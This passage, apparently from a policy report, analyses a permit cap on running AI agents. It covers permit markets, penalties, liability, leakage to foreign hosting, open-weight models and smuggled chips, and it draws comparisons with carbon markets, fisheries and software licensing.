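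Separate payments for such small amounts wouldn't make sense, since a 30-cent card fee would be 24 times the price of that six-minute permit. Model providers and cloud companies would probably lease permits in bulk and include the cost in what they charge for tokens or chips, so most customers would never deal with the permit market.

This would be convenient, but the largest AI companies would become the main dealers in permits even if the government had given them none. A provider could serve its own agents first when permits were scarce and tell other customers that none were left. To prevent that, the government could require large holders to lease permits through a public exchange, where sellers can't see who is buying and everyone pays the same hourly price.

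### Hoarding, holding limits and newcomers

A firm that leaves permits unused may be trying to raise the price, or it may be keeping a reserve for a busy day. Airports take away unused take-off and landing slots. In Europe, an airline normally has to use at least 80 percent of its slots to keep them for the next season. When travel collapsed in early 2020, some airlines flew nearly empty planes to keep their slots until the EU suspended the rule.

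Deployers could get around such a rule much more cheaply, because an agent that does almost nothing costs a few cents a day to run. A better rule would lease out idle permits automatically and pay their owners the market price. An owner keeping a reserve would lose little, because it could lease permits back when it needed them. But a firm could still run pointless agents to raise the price. The rule also would not affect the earlier example in which A starts with every permit and runs 100,000 useful but low-value agents.

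A holding limit addresses the problem more directly but can be expensive. Suppose no firm may use more than 500,000 permits. Firm A then has to switch off 100,000 agents worth between 2 and 4 dollars a day each, and the small deployers replace them with agents worth between 0 and 2 dollars. The country loses 200,000 dollars a day, or 73 million a year. That is less than half the loss when Firm A controls all the permits, but far more than the loss in a market that works well.

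The limit could instead apply to long-term ownership, with firms free to lease as many permits as they need. This would stop A from withholding a large stock of permits from the market, although as a big buyer it could still try to push the price down. Drawing on Iceland's experience, lawmakers would have to count permits held by partly owned companies. They would also have to count permits that a provider controls on its customers' behalf.

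New companies need a way to get permits without depending on their competitors. The EU sets aside some free allowances for new plants, but Hahn and Stavins class free permits for entrants with output-based grants, which encourage extra production. Free permits for entrants could also lead existing companies to set up new subsidiaries to claim them. The government could instead hold back 50,000 of the 1 million permits and sell them every hour at the market price, with a limit on how many each buyer may take. A start-up with 100 agents would pay about 200 dollars a day, the same rate per agent as the largest AI company.

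## Penalties for running agents without permits

A start-up that runs 100 agents without permits saves about 200 dollars a day. A penalty deters it only if the start-up expects to lose more than that by cheating. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in these terms in 1968, and the basic condition is

p × F > s

where p is the chance of getting caught in a year, F is the penalty and s is the year's saving. A permit at 2 dollars a day costs 730 dollars a year. If the chance of getting caught is 1 percent, the fine has to exceed 730/0.01, or 73,000 dollars per agent.

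| Chance of getting caught in a year | Fine per agent must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 730,000 dollars |
| 1 percent | 73,000 dollars |
| 10 percent | 7,300 dollars |
| 50 percent | 1,460 dollars |
| 100 percent | 730 dollars |

Improving detection is usually better than raising fines. Courts may refuse to impose a fine a hundred times larger than what the offender saved by not having a permit, especially on a household that forgot to renew one. Criminologists also generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

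The fine should rise and fall with the permit price. If demand for agents grew by half and a permit cost 5.33 dollars a day, running an agent without one would save 1,945 dollars a year. A fine of 73,000 dollars would then no longer deter anyone with a 1 percent chance of getting caught.

### Offenders who cannot pay

Suppose a company saves 730,000 dollars a year by running 1,000 agents without permits. If the chance of detection is 1 percent a year, the fine would have to exceed 73 million dollars to deter it. If the company owns only 5 million dollars, its expected loss is at most 50,000 dollars a year, so breaking the rule is still profitable however large the official fine is. To deter this company, inspectors would have to raise the chance of detection above 14.6 percent.

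Fines do not deter a shell company without assets. The government could require a deposit before a deployer runs any agents, but at a 10 percent chance of detection the deposit would have to be 7,300 dollars per agent, ten times the yearly cost of a permit. Honest start-ups would struggle to raise that much. The government could instead punish managers personally or make the company that hosts the agents share the liability.

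### Automatic fines for air pollution

Under the U.S. Code, a power plant that emits more sulphur dioxide than its allowances cover owes $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation since 1990. The owner must pay without waiting for a demand. The Environmental Protection Agency also takes back one allowance for each excess ton, so the plant has fewer to use later.

Very few power plants in EPA's Acid Rain Program emit more than their permits allow. In 2004 only four of 3,391 generating units did, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program 2004 Progress Report* (2005). They exceeded their permits by 465 tons, out of 10.3 million tons emitted across the whole programme, and paid fines of $2,963 a ton, or about $1.4 million in total. No unit exceeded its permits in 2005, and EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) gives a compliance rate of 100 percent for 2022.

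The fine only partly explains the compliance. Continuous monitors in the smokestacks make detection nearly certain, so even a modest fine is enough. Allowances generally cost less than 200 dollars until the end of 2003, but EPA's *Acid Rain Program 2005 Progress Report* (2006) puts the price at about 1,550 dollars by the end of 2005. The fine was then only about twice the price of an allowance, yet nobody exceeded the limit.

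Compliance was also easy. Companies had 17.1 million allowances available for 2004, far more than they needed, and could buy any they lacked until 1 March of the following year. The same grace period wouldn't work for a cap on running agents, because buying a permit afterwards doesn't help supervisors who had too many agents to watch at the time.

The European Union fines companies 100 euros for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit without an allowance, an amount that rises with inflation, and publishes their names, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. Companies still owe the missing allowances after paying the fine. Without that rule, the fine would have acted almost as a price ceiling in 2022 and 2023, when an allowance cost more than 80 euros on average.

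National authorities fined 31 of 8,704 industrial sites and 11 of 393 aircraft operators for 2024, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025). The rate for aircraft operators was about eight times as high, perhaps because many of them are small and some fly only private planes. A cap on agents would cover even more small users.

These figures leave out any company that under-reports its emissions without getting caught. Authorities vary in how closely they check reports. Finland analysed every industrial site's report in detail, while Sweden did so for 5 percent.

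### Carlos Rafael's false catch reports

Carlos Rafael evaded New England fishing quotas by lying about his catch. His 36 boats controlled a fifth of the region's cod quota, according to Hakai Magazine. Between 2012 and January 2016, he misreported about 782,812 pounds of fish, according to *Owner of One of the Nation’s Largest Commercial Fishing Businesses Sentenced*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. He recorded cod, sole and other fish with strict quotas as haddock or other species with generous quotas.

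Regulators can normally check a boat's report against that of the dealer who buys its fish. Rafael was his own dealer, and WRAL's *A Famed Fishing Port Staggers as Its ‘Codfather’ Goes to Jail* reports that prosecutors said this made it easier to lie. AI companies that count their own agents would be in a similar position.

The case began when Rafael put his business up for sale in January 2015. Tax investigators posing as buyers contacted him in May and met him twice in June, according to GBH's *Part 6* (2026). They pretended to be organised criminals, and Rafael told them a New York buyer had recently paid him $668,000 in cash. A speaker on a podcast from NOAA Fisheries, the federal fisheries regulator, recalls that officials had no idea how extensive the fraud was before the investigation.

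In 2017 a judge sentenced Carlos Rafael to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $300,000 in fines and restitution. A civil settlement in 2019 added a $3 million penalty, banned him from commercial fishing for life and required him to sell his boats and permits, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Details of the Settlement of the Government's Civil Case Against Carlos Rafael*. He could keep the proceeds. Seventeen of his captains were suspended for 20 to 200 days.

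The payments come to about 4 dollars for each misreported pound. If Rafael had a one in ten chance of getting caught, his expected payment was about 40 cents a pound, well below the price of cod. So prison and the ban probably deterred others more than the money did.

Rafael's fraud also led to penalties for other fishers. New England's boats share quota in groups called sectors, and NOAA Fisheries withdrew its approval of the operating plan for his whole sector. The regional fishery council later recommended letting the sector lease out its quota if it first made up for all the known overfishing, according to National Fisherman. Collective punishment gives members a reason to watch each other, but it also hurts members who had no way of knowing about the fraud.

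### How much software is unlicensed

Unlicensed software is a closer parallel to agents run without permits than fishing or air pollution is, because anyone can install another copy in minutes. BSA, a trade group for large software companies, estimated that 37 percent of the software on the world's personal computers was unlicensed in 2017. Its estimate was 15 percent for the United States and 66 percent for China.

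BSA's researchers estimate the number of unlicensed programs indirectly, because nobody can count them directly. They multiply the number of computers by the average number of programs on each, which they get from surveys, to estimate how many programs are installed. Then they subtract the number of programs people paid for, which they estimate by dividing software companies' revenue by the average price of a program.

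This method is sensitive to small errors. Suppose 100 computers have 10 programs each, and companies earned $63,000 from those programs. If the average price was $100, people paid for 630 of the 1,000 programs, and 37 percent are unlicensed. If the average price was actually $90, people paid for 700, and 30 percent are unlicensed.

The industry's estimates of lost money are more doubtful. BSA valued the unlicensed software of 2017 at 46.3 billion dollars, and its earlier reports described such figures as losses. Counting the full value as a loss assumes that everyone with an unlicensed copy would otherwise have bought one. If only one in ten would have, the lost sales would be 4.6 billion dollars. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office reported that experts questioned this assumption and the way BSA extended its survey results to other countries. BSA also campaigns for stricter enforcement,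 so it benefits from high figures.

Even the American rate would make a cap on agents largely ineffective. If 1 million agents had permits and 15 percent of all running agents did not, about 1.176 million would run in total. The cap would prevent only about 24,000 of the 200,000 agents it was meant to stop.

The software figures are most relevant to open-weight models on privately owned machines, because cloud companies and model providers can refuse to run agents that lack permits.

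### A ladder of sanctions

Many breaches will be mistakes, so the first penalty should be mild. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended that regulators begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if persuasion fails. Suppose the insurance company has 280 permits but runs 300 agents for ten days, which saves it 400 dollars. A regulator could respond as follows.

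| Sanction | Effect on the company | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up permits | Leaves 20 permits unused for ten days | Any breach, including a software error |
| Automatic fine | Pays ten times the permit price, or 4,000 dollars | Any breach the company did not promptly report |
| Audit and publicity | Pays for an outside audit, and the regulator publishes its name | A second breach within a year |
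| Trading ban | Cannot sell or lease out permits | Unreliable records |
| Loss of access | Cloud companies and model providers refuse its agents for a month | Repeated or deliberate breaches |
| Seizure and prosecution | Loses its chips, and managers may go to prison | Hidden agents or false records |

Make-up permits alone don't deter cheating, because a company that gets caught loses only what it saved. Together with the fine, they cost the company 11 times what it saved, so cheating stops being profitable once the chance of detection exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent. The regulator needs the stronger sanctions for agents it has a lower chance of detecting.

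Some of these measures already exist in Europe's carbon market. The European Commission lists six countries that can stop industrial companies from selling allowances after irregularities and eight that can imprison offenders.

Losing access would be severe for the insurance company, since 250 of its 280 agents run on other companies' servers. It would also hurt customers waiting for their claims. The regulator could start by blocking new agents and letting those already working finish. For a hospital, it could appoint an outside manager instead. Any cut-off also needs a fast appeal, because the permit server's records may be wrong.

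A company with its own chips can ignore a cloud ban, so the final penalty is seizing the chips. A company that loses an older chip worth $30,000 that runs 1.4 agents loses about $21,000 per agent, which deters cheating if the chance of detection is above 3.4 percent. If a GB300 costs $60,000 and runs 57.5 agents, the loss is only about $1,000 per agent, and the chance of detection has to be about 70 percent. Seizure therefore deters less as chips improve, unless the government adds a fine for each agent.

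### Who is liable

The deployer should normally pay, because it decides how many agents to run and keeps the money it saves. But the deployer, the host that runs the chips and the developer of the model may be three different companies. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should connect an AI's actions to the people most able to control them. For permits, that would put the liability on different companies in different cases:

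- If a deployer hides agents on its own machines, the deployer is liable.
- If a host starts an agent without checking its permit, the host and the deployer are both liable, and the government can collect the fine from either.
- If a developer's software starts extra agents without requesting permits, the developer is liable. The householder who tapped "Yes" once had no reason to expect seventeen copies.
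- If a developer only published the weights, it is not liable for what others do with them. It can't see or stop the copies, so making it pay would come close to banning open-weight models.

Host liability also helps when a deployer can't pay. Hosts usually have more money, and they can demand deposits from customers they don't trust. But they might turn away small or unusual customers to be safe. As a compromise, the law could protect hosts from liability if they check every permit and quickly stop any agent the regulator reports. American copyright law has treated websites similarly since 1998. It generally protects them from damages for files their users upload, provided they promptly remove illegal copies when the owner complains.

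### Secret breaches between countries

No court can collect a fine from a government that secretly breaks an international agreement. The other country's main threat is to stop complying too, which works only if it discovers the breach in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time available to discover a breach shrinks as countries acquire more chips. The model covers a pause in AI development, not a cap on running agents.

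In one scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to stop making their AI more capable. Both continue safety research, and their computing power still doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because it initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. If the follower resumes later, it catches up faster because it has more chips.

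Gan then assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and the other doesn't respond in time. Successful cheating therefore raises a country's payoff by 0.7, while getting caught leaves it 2.2 lower than success would. By the same condition as for fines, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent, to deter cheating.

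Inspectors have to reach that 32 percent before the follower catches up, so monitoring becomes more expensive when they have less time. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement and won't pay more than that for monitoring.

| Month in which the breach begins | Months needed to catch up | Cost of monitoring for each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
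| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the assumptions. It can last 31.8 months instead of 18.9 if monitoring costs half as much, but it can't start if monitoring costs twice as much. It can last only 10.9 months if there is a two-month delay in responding to a breach, or if computing power doubles every three months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months.

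Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in Gan's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. Even with enough monitoring to deter a breach, an attempted breach would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that rate to 10 percent would cost each country about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

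A country that secretly broke a cap on agents could act faster because it would not have to develop a better model first. The time left to respond would depend on how soon the extra agents gave that country a decisive advantage, which Gan does not estimate. A late breach would still be more dangerous than an early one, as with the growing stock of chips that worries Davidson.

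## Leakage to agents outside the cap

The insurance company could avoid both permits and penalties by running its extra agents in a country that has no cap. Economists call this kind of shift leakage, and they measure it as a ratio:

leakage rate = rise outside the cap / fall inside the cap

In the hypothetical country, the cap removes 200,000 agents. If deployers respond by starting 120,000 agents elsewhere, the leakage rate is 60 percent and the world has only 80,000 fewer agents. Agents that would have started abroad without the cap don't count as leakage.

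How much leakage matters depends on the purpose of the cap. If the aim is to relieve an overloaded local grid, it doesn't matter if agents move abroad. If the aim is to protect clerks' jobs, a foreign agent that settles the same insurance claims does as much damage as a domestic one. Leakage can even leave a country worse off than it would be without a cap. If foreign agents get less supervision and each does twice as much harm, 120,000 of them do as much harm as 240,000 at home, which is more than the cap prevented.

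### Power plants around a carbon market

Since January 2009, large power plants in a group of north-eastern US states have needed an allowance for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. This market, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, doesn't cover Ohio, and it didn't cover Pennsylvania in the years researchers have studied most. Plants in both states can send electricity into the capped states over existing lines.

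Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used data on electricity generation and transmission to see whether production had moved out of the capped states. They compared how heavily plants ran in those states, in Pennsylvania and Ohio, and in other states that the market should not have affected. Coal plants in the capped states ran less, and efficient gas plants in the surrounding region ran more. Stump (2025), in *Cap-and-trade, clean energy, and negative leakage*, reports their estimate that emissions fell by 8.8 million tons inside the market and rose by 4.5 million tons in Pennsylvania and Ohio, which is a leakage rate of about 51 percent.

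An efficient gas plant emits less than half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant for the same electricity, so the share of generation that moved was probably larger than 51 percent. Similarly, the share of agents that moves outside a cap can differ from the share of harm that moves.

Other studies of American electricity markets are less conclusive. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) combined the results of four of them. On average, generation outside the capped states rose, but the margin of error included no change. Gas also became cheaper over the same years, which would have favoured gas plants even without a carbon market.

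### Factories in Europe

By contrast, *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of leakage. The study estimated the carbon dioxide emitted abroad to make Europe's imports and in Europe to make its exports, then checked whether trade had shifted most in the industries where the EU's carbon market raised costs most. A 2017 version tried four measures of how strict the policy was and reached the same conclusion. *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan) put the cost of carbon at between 0.1 and 50 percent of a product's price, which is enough variation for a large effect to show up.

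Companies had little reason to leave in those years, because they received most of their allowances free. According to the European Commission, free allowances still covered nearly half of the emissions from power plants and factories in the market in 2024. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, add that carbon prices had changed too little for researchers to detect much effect, so they studied energy prices, which have varied far more, in 38 countries. When energy became 10 percent more expensive for an industry, its emissions fell by about 5 percent and the carbon in its exports by about 3 percent, while the carbon in imports hardly changed. Production may therefore move mainly because foreign customers switch suppliers.

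The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* also found some leakage in data on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The typical leakage rate was about 3 percent, but the average was 14 percent because some industries, such as basic metals, had much higher rates. Small open economies also had higher rates.

Trade figures can miss companies that leave gradually. Chen and colleagues found clearer evidence of this in studies of investment, where companies subject to a carbon price opened more subsidiaries in places without one. This happened even in China's regional trial markets, where a tonne of carbon dioxide cost only about 5 dollars.

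### Boats that moved to neighbouring fisheries

In May 2010 most of New England's cod and haddock boats joined sectors, groups that share a catch quota. Some members could now lease out their quota and either leave their boats idle or use them to catch other species. In *Spillovers in Regional Fisheries Management*, Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2014) examined whether these members had moved south into Mid-Atlantic fisheries.

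The study used landing records from January 2006 to November 2011 to compare sector members with Mid-Atlantic fishers who had never landed New England groundfish. After the change, members who had stopped fishing their own quota landed 1,296 pounds more Mid-Atlantic fish every four months, relative to the comparison group. Sector members as a whole earned $5,050 more from Mid-Atlantic fish over the same period.

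Cunningham and colleagues tested the method by pretending that the programme had begun in 2008 and looking for an effect that could not exist. Several of their other results failed this test because the two groups were already diverging. There is still real evidence that boats moved, but it is uneven. It was strongest, including in the version they published in 2016, for fish that crews could catch with the same nets and sell to the same buyers.

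The extra fishing may not have increased the total catch, because the Mid-Atlantic species had their own catch limits. Where those limits were binding, the newcomers took fish that local crews would otherwise have caught.

### Why the results differ

Leakage was greatest where switching was easy. Households can't tell whether their electricity came from New York or Ohio, and the power lines and spare gas plants already existed. Many New England boats already had permits for Mid-Atlantic fish. But a steelmaker that moves has to build a new plant, ship a heavy product and win over customers. Free allowances also gave European companies a reason to stay.

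Computer models of carbon markets predict more leakage than studies of trade have found. Chen and colleagues reviewed 25 modelling studies and found an average leakage rate of 27 percent, with estimates from −8 to 90 percent. A negative rate means emissions outside the market also fell, for example because clean technology spread.

Agents are most like electricity, because a deployer can switch to the same model on a foreign server within minutes and get the same output. Agents may be even easier to move, since power lines carry a limited amount of electricity over limited distances, while an agent's text can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second.

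### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU's main new protection against leakage is a charge on the emissions from making imported goods. It began on 1 January 2026, after a trial in which importers only had to report those emissions. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) lists the covered goods as steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. DevelopmentAid explains that importers have to buy certificates whose price follows the auction price of EU allowances, and can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Importers are due to hand in their first certificates in 2027.

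Suppose making a tonne of steel abroad emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, an EU allowance costs 80 euros, and the producer has already paid 20 euros per tonne of emissions at home. The importer owes 2 × (80 − 20), or 120 euros. Importers currently owe less because European steelmakers still get free allowances, which the charge will gradually replace.

The charge on steel gives companies a reason to import products made of steel instead. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026) to extend the charge to 417 products further down the supply chain from 1 January 2028 (The News International, *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee*, 2026). The deal still needs formal adoption. It includes an emergency brake for price spikes (Silva, *European Council, Parliament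 provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, 2026).

The charge does not help European companies that sell abroad, where they compete with producers who pay little or nothing for carbon. *Export Carbon Leakage* (2026), an interim report for Germany's environment agency, examines ways to help these exporters.

### Hosting agents abroad

Foreign data centres could easily take in the agents that a national cap displaces. Li and Bye estimate that AI memory shipped through 2027 could run at least 33 million of the most capable agents worldwide, and 120,000 is less than half a percent of that. The displaced agents would be just as capable, because they could use the same models. Running them across the Atlantic would add little delay, because a signal makes the round trip in less than a tenth of a second, while a typical tool in the June benchmark took about a second to respond.

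The main obstacle to moving agents abroad is the extra cost, such as legal work, contracts and complying with rules that keep some medical or financial records in the country. Let c be this extra cost in dollars per agent per day. No deployer will pay more than c for a permit, because running the agent abroad would then be cheaper. In the hypothetical country, where the price is P = 12 − 10N dollars for N million agents, deployers therefore run (12 − c)/10 million agents in total, with one million at home and the rest abroad.

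| Extra cost abroad, dollars a day | Permit price | Agents abroad | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 dollars | 190,000 | 95 percent |
| 0.80 | 0.80 dollars | 120,000 | 60 percent |
| 1.50 | 1.50 dollars | 50,000 | 25 percent |
| 2 or more | 2 dollars | 0 | 0 |

The leakage rate in this example is 1 − c/p, where p is the permit price if nobody can go abroad. It rises as the cap becomes more restrictive. If demand doubled, p would be 7 dollars, and an extra cost of 80 cents would make the leakage rate 89 percent, with 1.24 million agents abroad. At the original demand, leakage also lowers the permit price to 80 cents a day, so the million permits are worth 292 million dollars a year instead of 730 million.

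The true extra cost will vary between deployers, and nobody has measured it. Bornstein and Bedi object to a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres, partly because they expect even that modest charge to make companies relocate. The tax would add about 2 cents a day to the cost of running an agent on a GB300 chip, a hundredth of the price of a permit.

Free permits, which the EU uses to keep companies from leaving, would not work well under a cap on agents. A company could sell its free permits and still move its agents abroad. Giving free permits only for agents that run at home would raise the price of the remaining permits and cancel out the benefit, as with output benchmarks. Free permits can protect one exposed industry at the expense of others, but almost every industry that uses agents could move them abroad.

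### Open-weight models on private servers

Deployers could also stay in the country and run open-weight models on their own servers without permits. This would breach the cap, unlike hosting abroad, which may be legal, but the effect on the number of agents is the same.

A few buildings would be enough to run 120,000 agents. At the June benchmark's rates, that many agents need about 2,100 GB300 chips, or 29 racks, which draw about 2 megawatts. This is roughly as much power as 1,600 American homes use, so the site would not stand out among ordinary industrial customers. The chips would cost about $125 million at $60,000 each. The owner would avoid about $42,000 a year in permits per chip, so a company with many chips has much more to gain than a small business.

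Agents that use open-weight models would be somewhat less capable than the best agents. Scott Alexander, who runs the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in 2026 that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos in six to twelve months if current trends continued. Most office work does not need the best model, so a year's lag would discourage few deployers.

However, new open-weight models could stop appearing. Alexander points out that most come from a few Chinese companies, which already spend more than $100 million on training each one. If training costs $10 billion by 2030, they may stop giving the models away. Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. But people would still have the old ones, which can gain from better tools and faster chips.

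### Consumer hardware

Alexander argues that nobody could secretly train a leading AI model on ordinary phones and computers. Training spreads one calculation over many chips, which must constantly exchange their results. Consumer machines have too little memory and too slow a connection to do this efficiently. The largest training run so far to use chips in separate places reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Alexander concludes that even the Chinese government could not enlist that many without anybody noticing.

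The argument is convincing for training, but most of it does not apply to running agents. Two agents working on different tasks do not need to exchange anything, so a slow connection between their machines does not matter. Nobody has to enlist millions of machines either, because each owner can decide independently to run an agent. If the hypothetical country has 30 million personal computers, one in 250 would be enough for 120,000 agents.

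Memory still limits what these agents can do. A model with half a trillion weights takes up 250 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, and a top gaming graphics card holds 32. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at the same compression, which leaves room for the agent's working memory. Such a card can read its memory at about 1,800 gigabytes a second. It must read the weights once to produce each token, so it can produce at most 1,800/15, or 120, tokens a second, several times the speed of a typical agent. An ordinary laptop reads its memory at about 100 gigabytes a second and could produce only about 7 tokens a second. Many newer models run faster because they use only some of their weights for each token.

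Small models have improved quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single gaming graphics card performed as well on benchmarks as the best models from six to twelve months earlier. Small models may do worse on long tasks, where an agent has to keep track of many files and correct its own mistakes. But a cap displaces the least valuable agents first, and many of those agents do simple work that a small model can handle.

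Electricity costs deter owners from running agents outside the cap more than limited capability does. A gaming card that draws 500 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs 1.20 dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who ran one agent all day would save only 80 cents by avoiding a 2-dollar daily permit. If four agents shared the card, electricity would cost 30 cents per agent and the saving would rise to 1.70 dollars per agent.

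If production of consumer hardware were on track to reach about twice today's level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, Plan A suggests redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI. This remedy would not help either, because a chip that can't train a large model may still run a small one.

### Smuggled chips

If a government registered every AI chip and checked the agents on it, unregistered chips would become more valuable. The best evidence on how many unregistered chips might appear comes from smuggling in violation of American export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from court cases,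 advertisements and interviews.

Based on the June benchmark, all 140,000 chips could run about 196,000 agents if they performed like the H200, nearly as many as the cap removes. The same number of GB300s could run about 8 million. These agents would be as capable as any others that use open-weight models, because smuggled chips work the same as legal ones.

Court cases involve much smaller quantities. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case about a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to run some 7,500 agents. The newest systems may be harder to smuggle, since a rack of 72 GB300s weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling.

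China is an unusually large market, with big companies that want advanced chips and a government that does not enforce American law. A country that capped its own agents would have its own customs officers and police to enforce the cap. Smuggling would probably add less to leakage there than foreign hosting, which involves no illegal goods and gives deployers access to the same chips.

### Permits for foreign agents

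The equivalent of Europe's border charge would be a law requiring a permit for every agent that serves a customer in the country, wherever the agent runs. In the hypothetical country, the 120,000 agents abroad would then compete for the same 1 million permits. If every provider obeyed, the price would return to 2 dollars and 200,000 agents would again stop running.

The government could instead charge foreign agents the current permit price without counting them toward the cap. This is closer to the EU's method, since it doesn't limit how many border certificates importers can buy. It would remove the advantage of moving abroad but not guarantee a maximum number of agents. The stricter rule, which counts foreign agents, is therefore better if the cap is meant to keep a limited number of supervisors from having too many agents to oversee.

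Large providers would probably comply. Alexander notes that when the United States tells foreign companies to block American users, they always do. Some people get around such blocks, but he expects only the technically skilled to bother. A small country has less influence, because a provider could stop serving it altogether.

The government can't easily inspect servers in another country, so it would depend on the provider's own count of its agents. The EU has a similar problem with emissions from foreign factories. Importers without verified data have to use default figures, which the EU generally sets high. A regulator could likewise assume a high number of agents for any provider that did not open its records to an independent auditor.

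The work of foreign agents can also enter the country inside a product. If a foreign company uses 1,000 agents to write an accounting program and then sells it, no agent is serving a domestic customer. The EU's extension to 417 more products addresses this problem for steel, where officials can estimate how much metal a product contains. Nobody can tell from a finished program how many agents worked on it, so the law could cover services such as claims handling but not most software, designs or research.

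Companies that sell abroad would be at a disadvantage, as European exporters are. A domestic translation firm would need permits for all its agents, while its foreign rivals would need them only for agents serving customers in the capped country. The government could exempt agents that serve foreign customers, but the number of agents running at home could then grow without limit.

Alaska has a different way to prevent leakage between fisheries. When some boats get catch shares in one fishery, the regulator often limits their combined catch in others to the proportion they took before. A government could similarly require companies, as a condition of holding permits, not to increase their share of agents abroad. This would stop permit holders from moving their agents abroad, but it wouldn't affect new companies that started there.

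None of these rules would stop all leakage. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lowered the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 27 percent.

### Limits on chip sales

A country that makes advanced chips or controls the technology behind them could refuse to sell to countries without a cap. The American country quotas of 2025 would have limited foreign capacity in roughly this way. Most governments could not do this, because only a few countries supply the essential parts and equipment.

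The United States has also attached conditions to individual sales. Alexander describes January 2026 rules that allow the sale of certain chips to China. The chipmaker has to identify its customers and their customers, certify that they will keep the chips physically secure, and have an outside laboratory confirm the chips' performance. A similar rule could require buyers to run agents only with permits, but the seller would need a way to check compliance after delivery.

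Sales limits work slowly. They don't remove chips that foreign companies already own, and better software can double the number of agents on those chips within months. The limits also raise chip prices in the restricted countries, which makes smuggling more profitable. Consumer hardware would be the hardest to restrict, because people buy the same graphics cards for games.

### Agreements between states

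Leakage between neighbouring countries matters much less if they all have caps. Agents that move between them need permits in the new country, just as New England's boats had to share the Mid-Atlantic's catch limits with local crews. In the carbon models, each additional 10 percent of world emissions under a carbon price lowers the leakage rate by about 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also cite a model in which one type of leakage from the EU falls from 28 to 3 percent if China joins its efforts.

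A border charge can encourage other countries to join. Crisis Response Journal's *The ripple effect* describes a study led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which found that Canada, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea were likely to respond to the EU's carbon border charge with carbon prices of their own. The world would then avoid 73 percent more emissions than if only the EU acted. Because the EU lets importers deduct carbon prices paid elsewhere, a government that introduces one keeps revenue that would otherwise go to Europe. A permit system for AI agents could offer the same deduction.

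The AI Futures Project proposes offering smaller powers a share of computing power in return for joining the agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors would have to catch breaches quickly, because in Gan's model the time available shrinks as chips accumulate.

One country with enough chips could host nearly everyone's agents if it stayed outside an international cap. At the June benchmark's rates, a data centre whose chips drew a gigawatt could run about 61 million agents. Carbon agreements don't have this problem, because a few small countries that stayed out would need hundreds of new plants to take over the world's steel production. The more countries joined the cap, the more a holdout could earn by staying out, because it would have fewer rivals for the displaced business. The cap would therefore need either limits on chip sales to countries that refuse to join or a rule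 that agents hosted there need permits to serve customers in member countries.

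## Judging whether the cap works

Suppose inspectors in the hypothetical country find 950,000 agents running, all with valid permits. Deployers are obeying the cap, but if they would have run only 950,000 agents anyway, the cap hasn't reduced the number. Even if the cap did stop some agents from running, supervisors may still miss as many mistakes as before because the remaining agents have become faster.

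An evaluator therefore has to ask separately whether deployers obeyed the cap, whether it changed what they did, and whether it reduced the harm. The first question is the easiest to answer, by comparing the number of agents with the number of permits. The other two require an estimate of what would have happened without the cap. Economists have tried to estimate this for fishing quotas and carbon markets, and an evaluator can learn from their mistakes as well as their results.

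### Catch shares and collapsed fisheries

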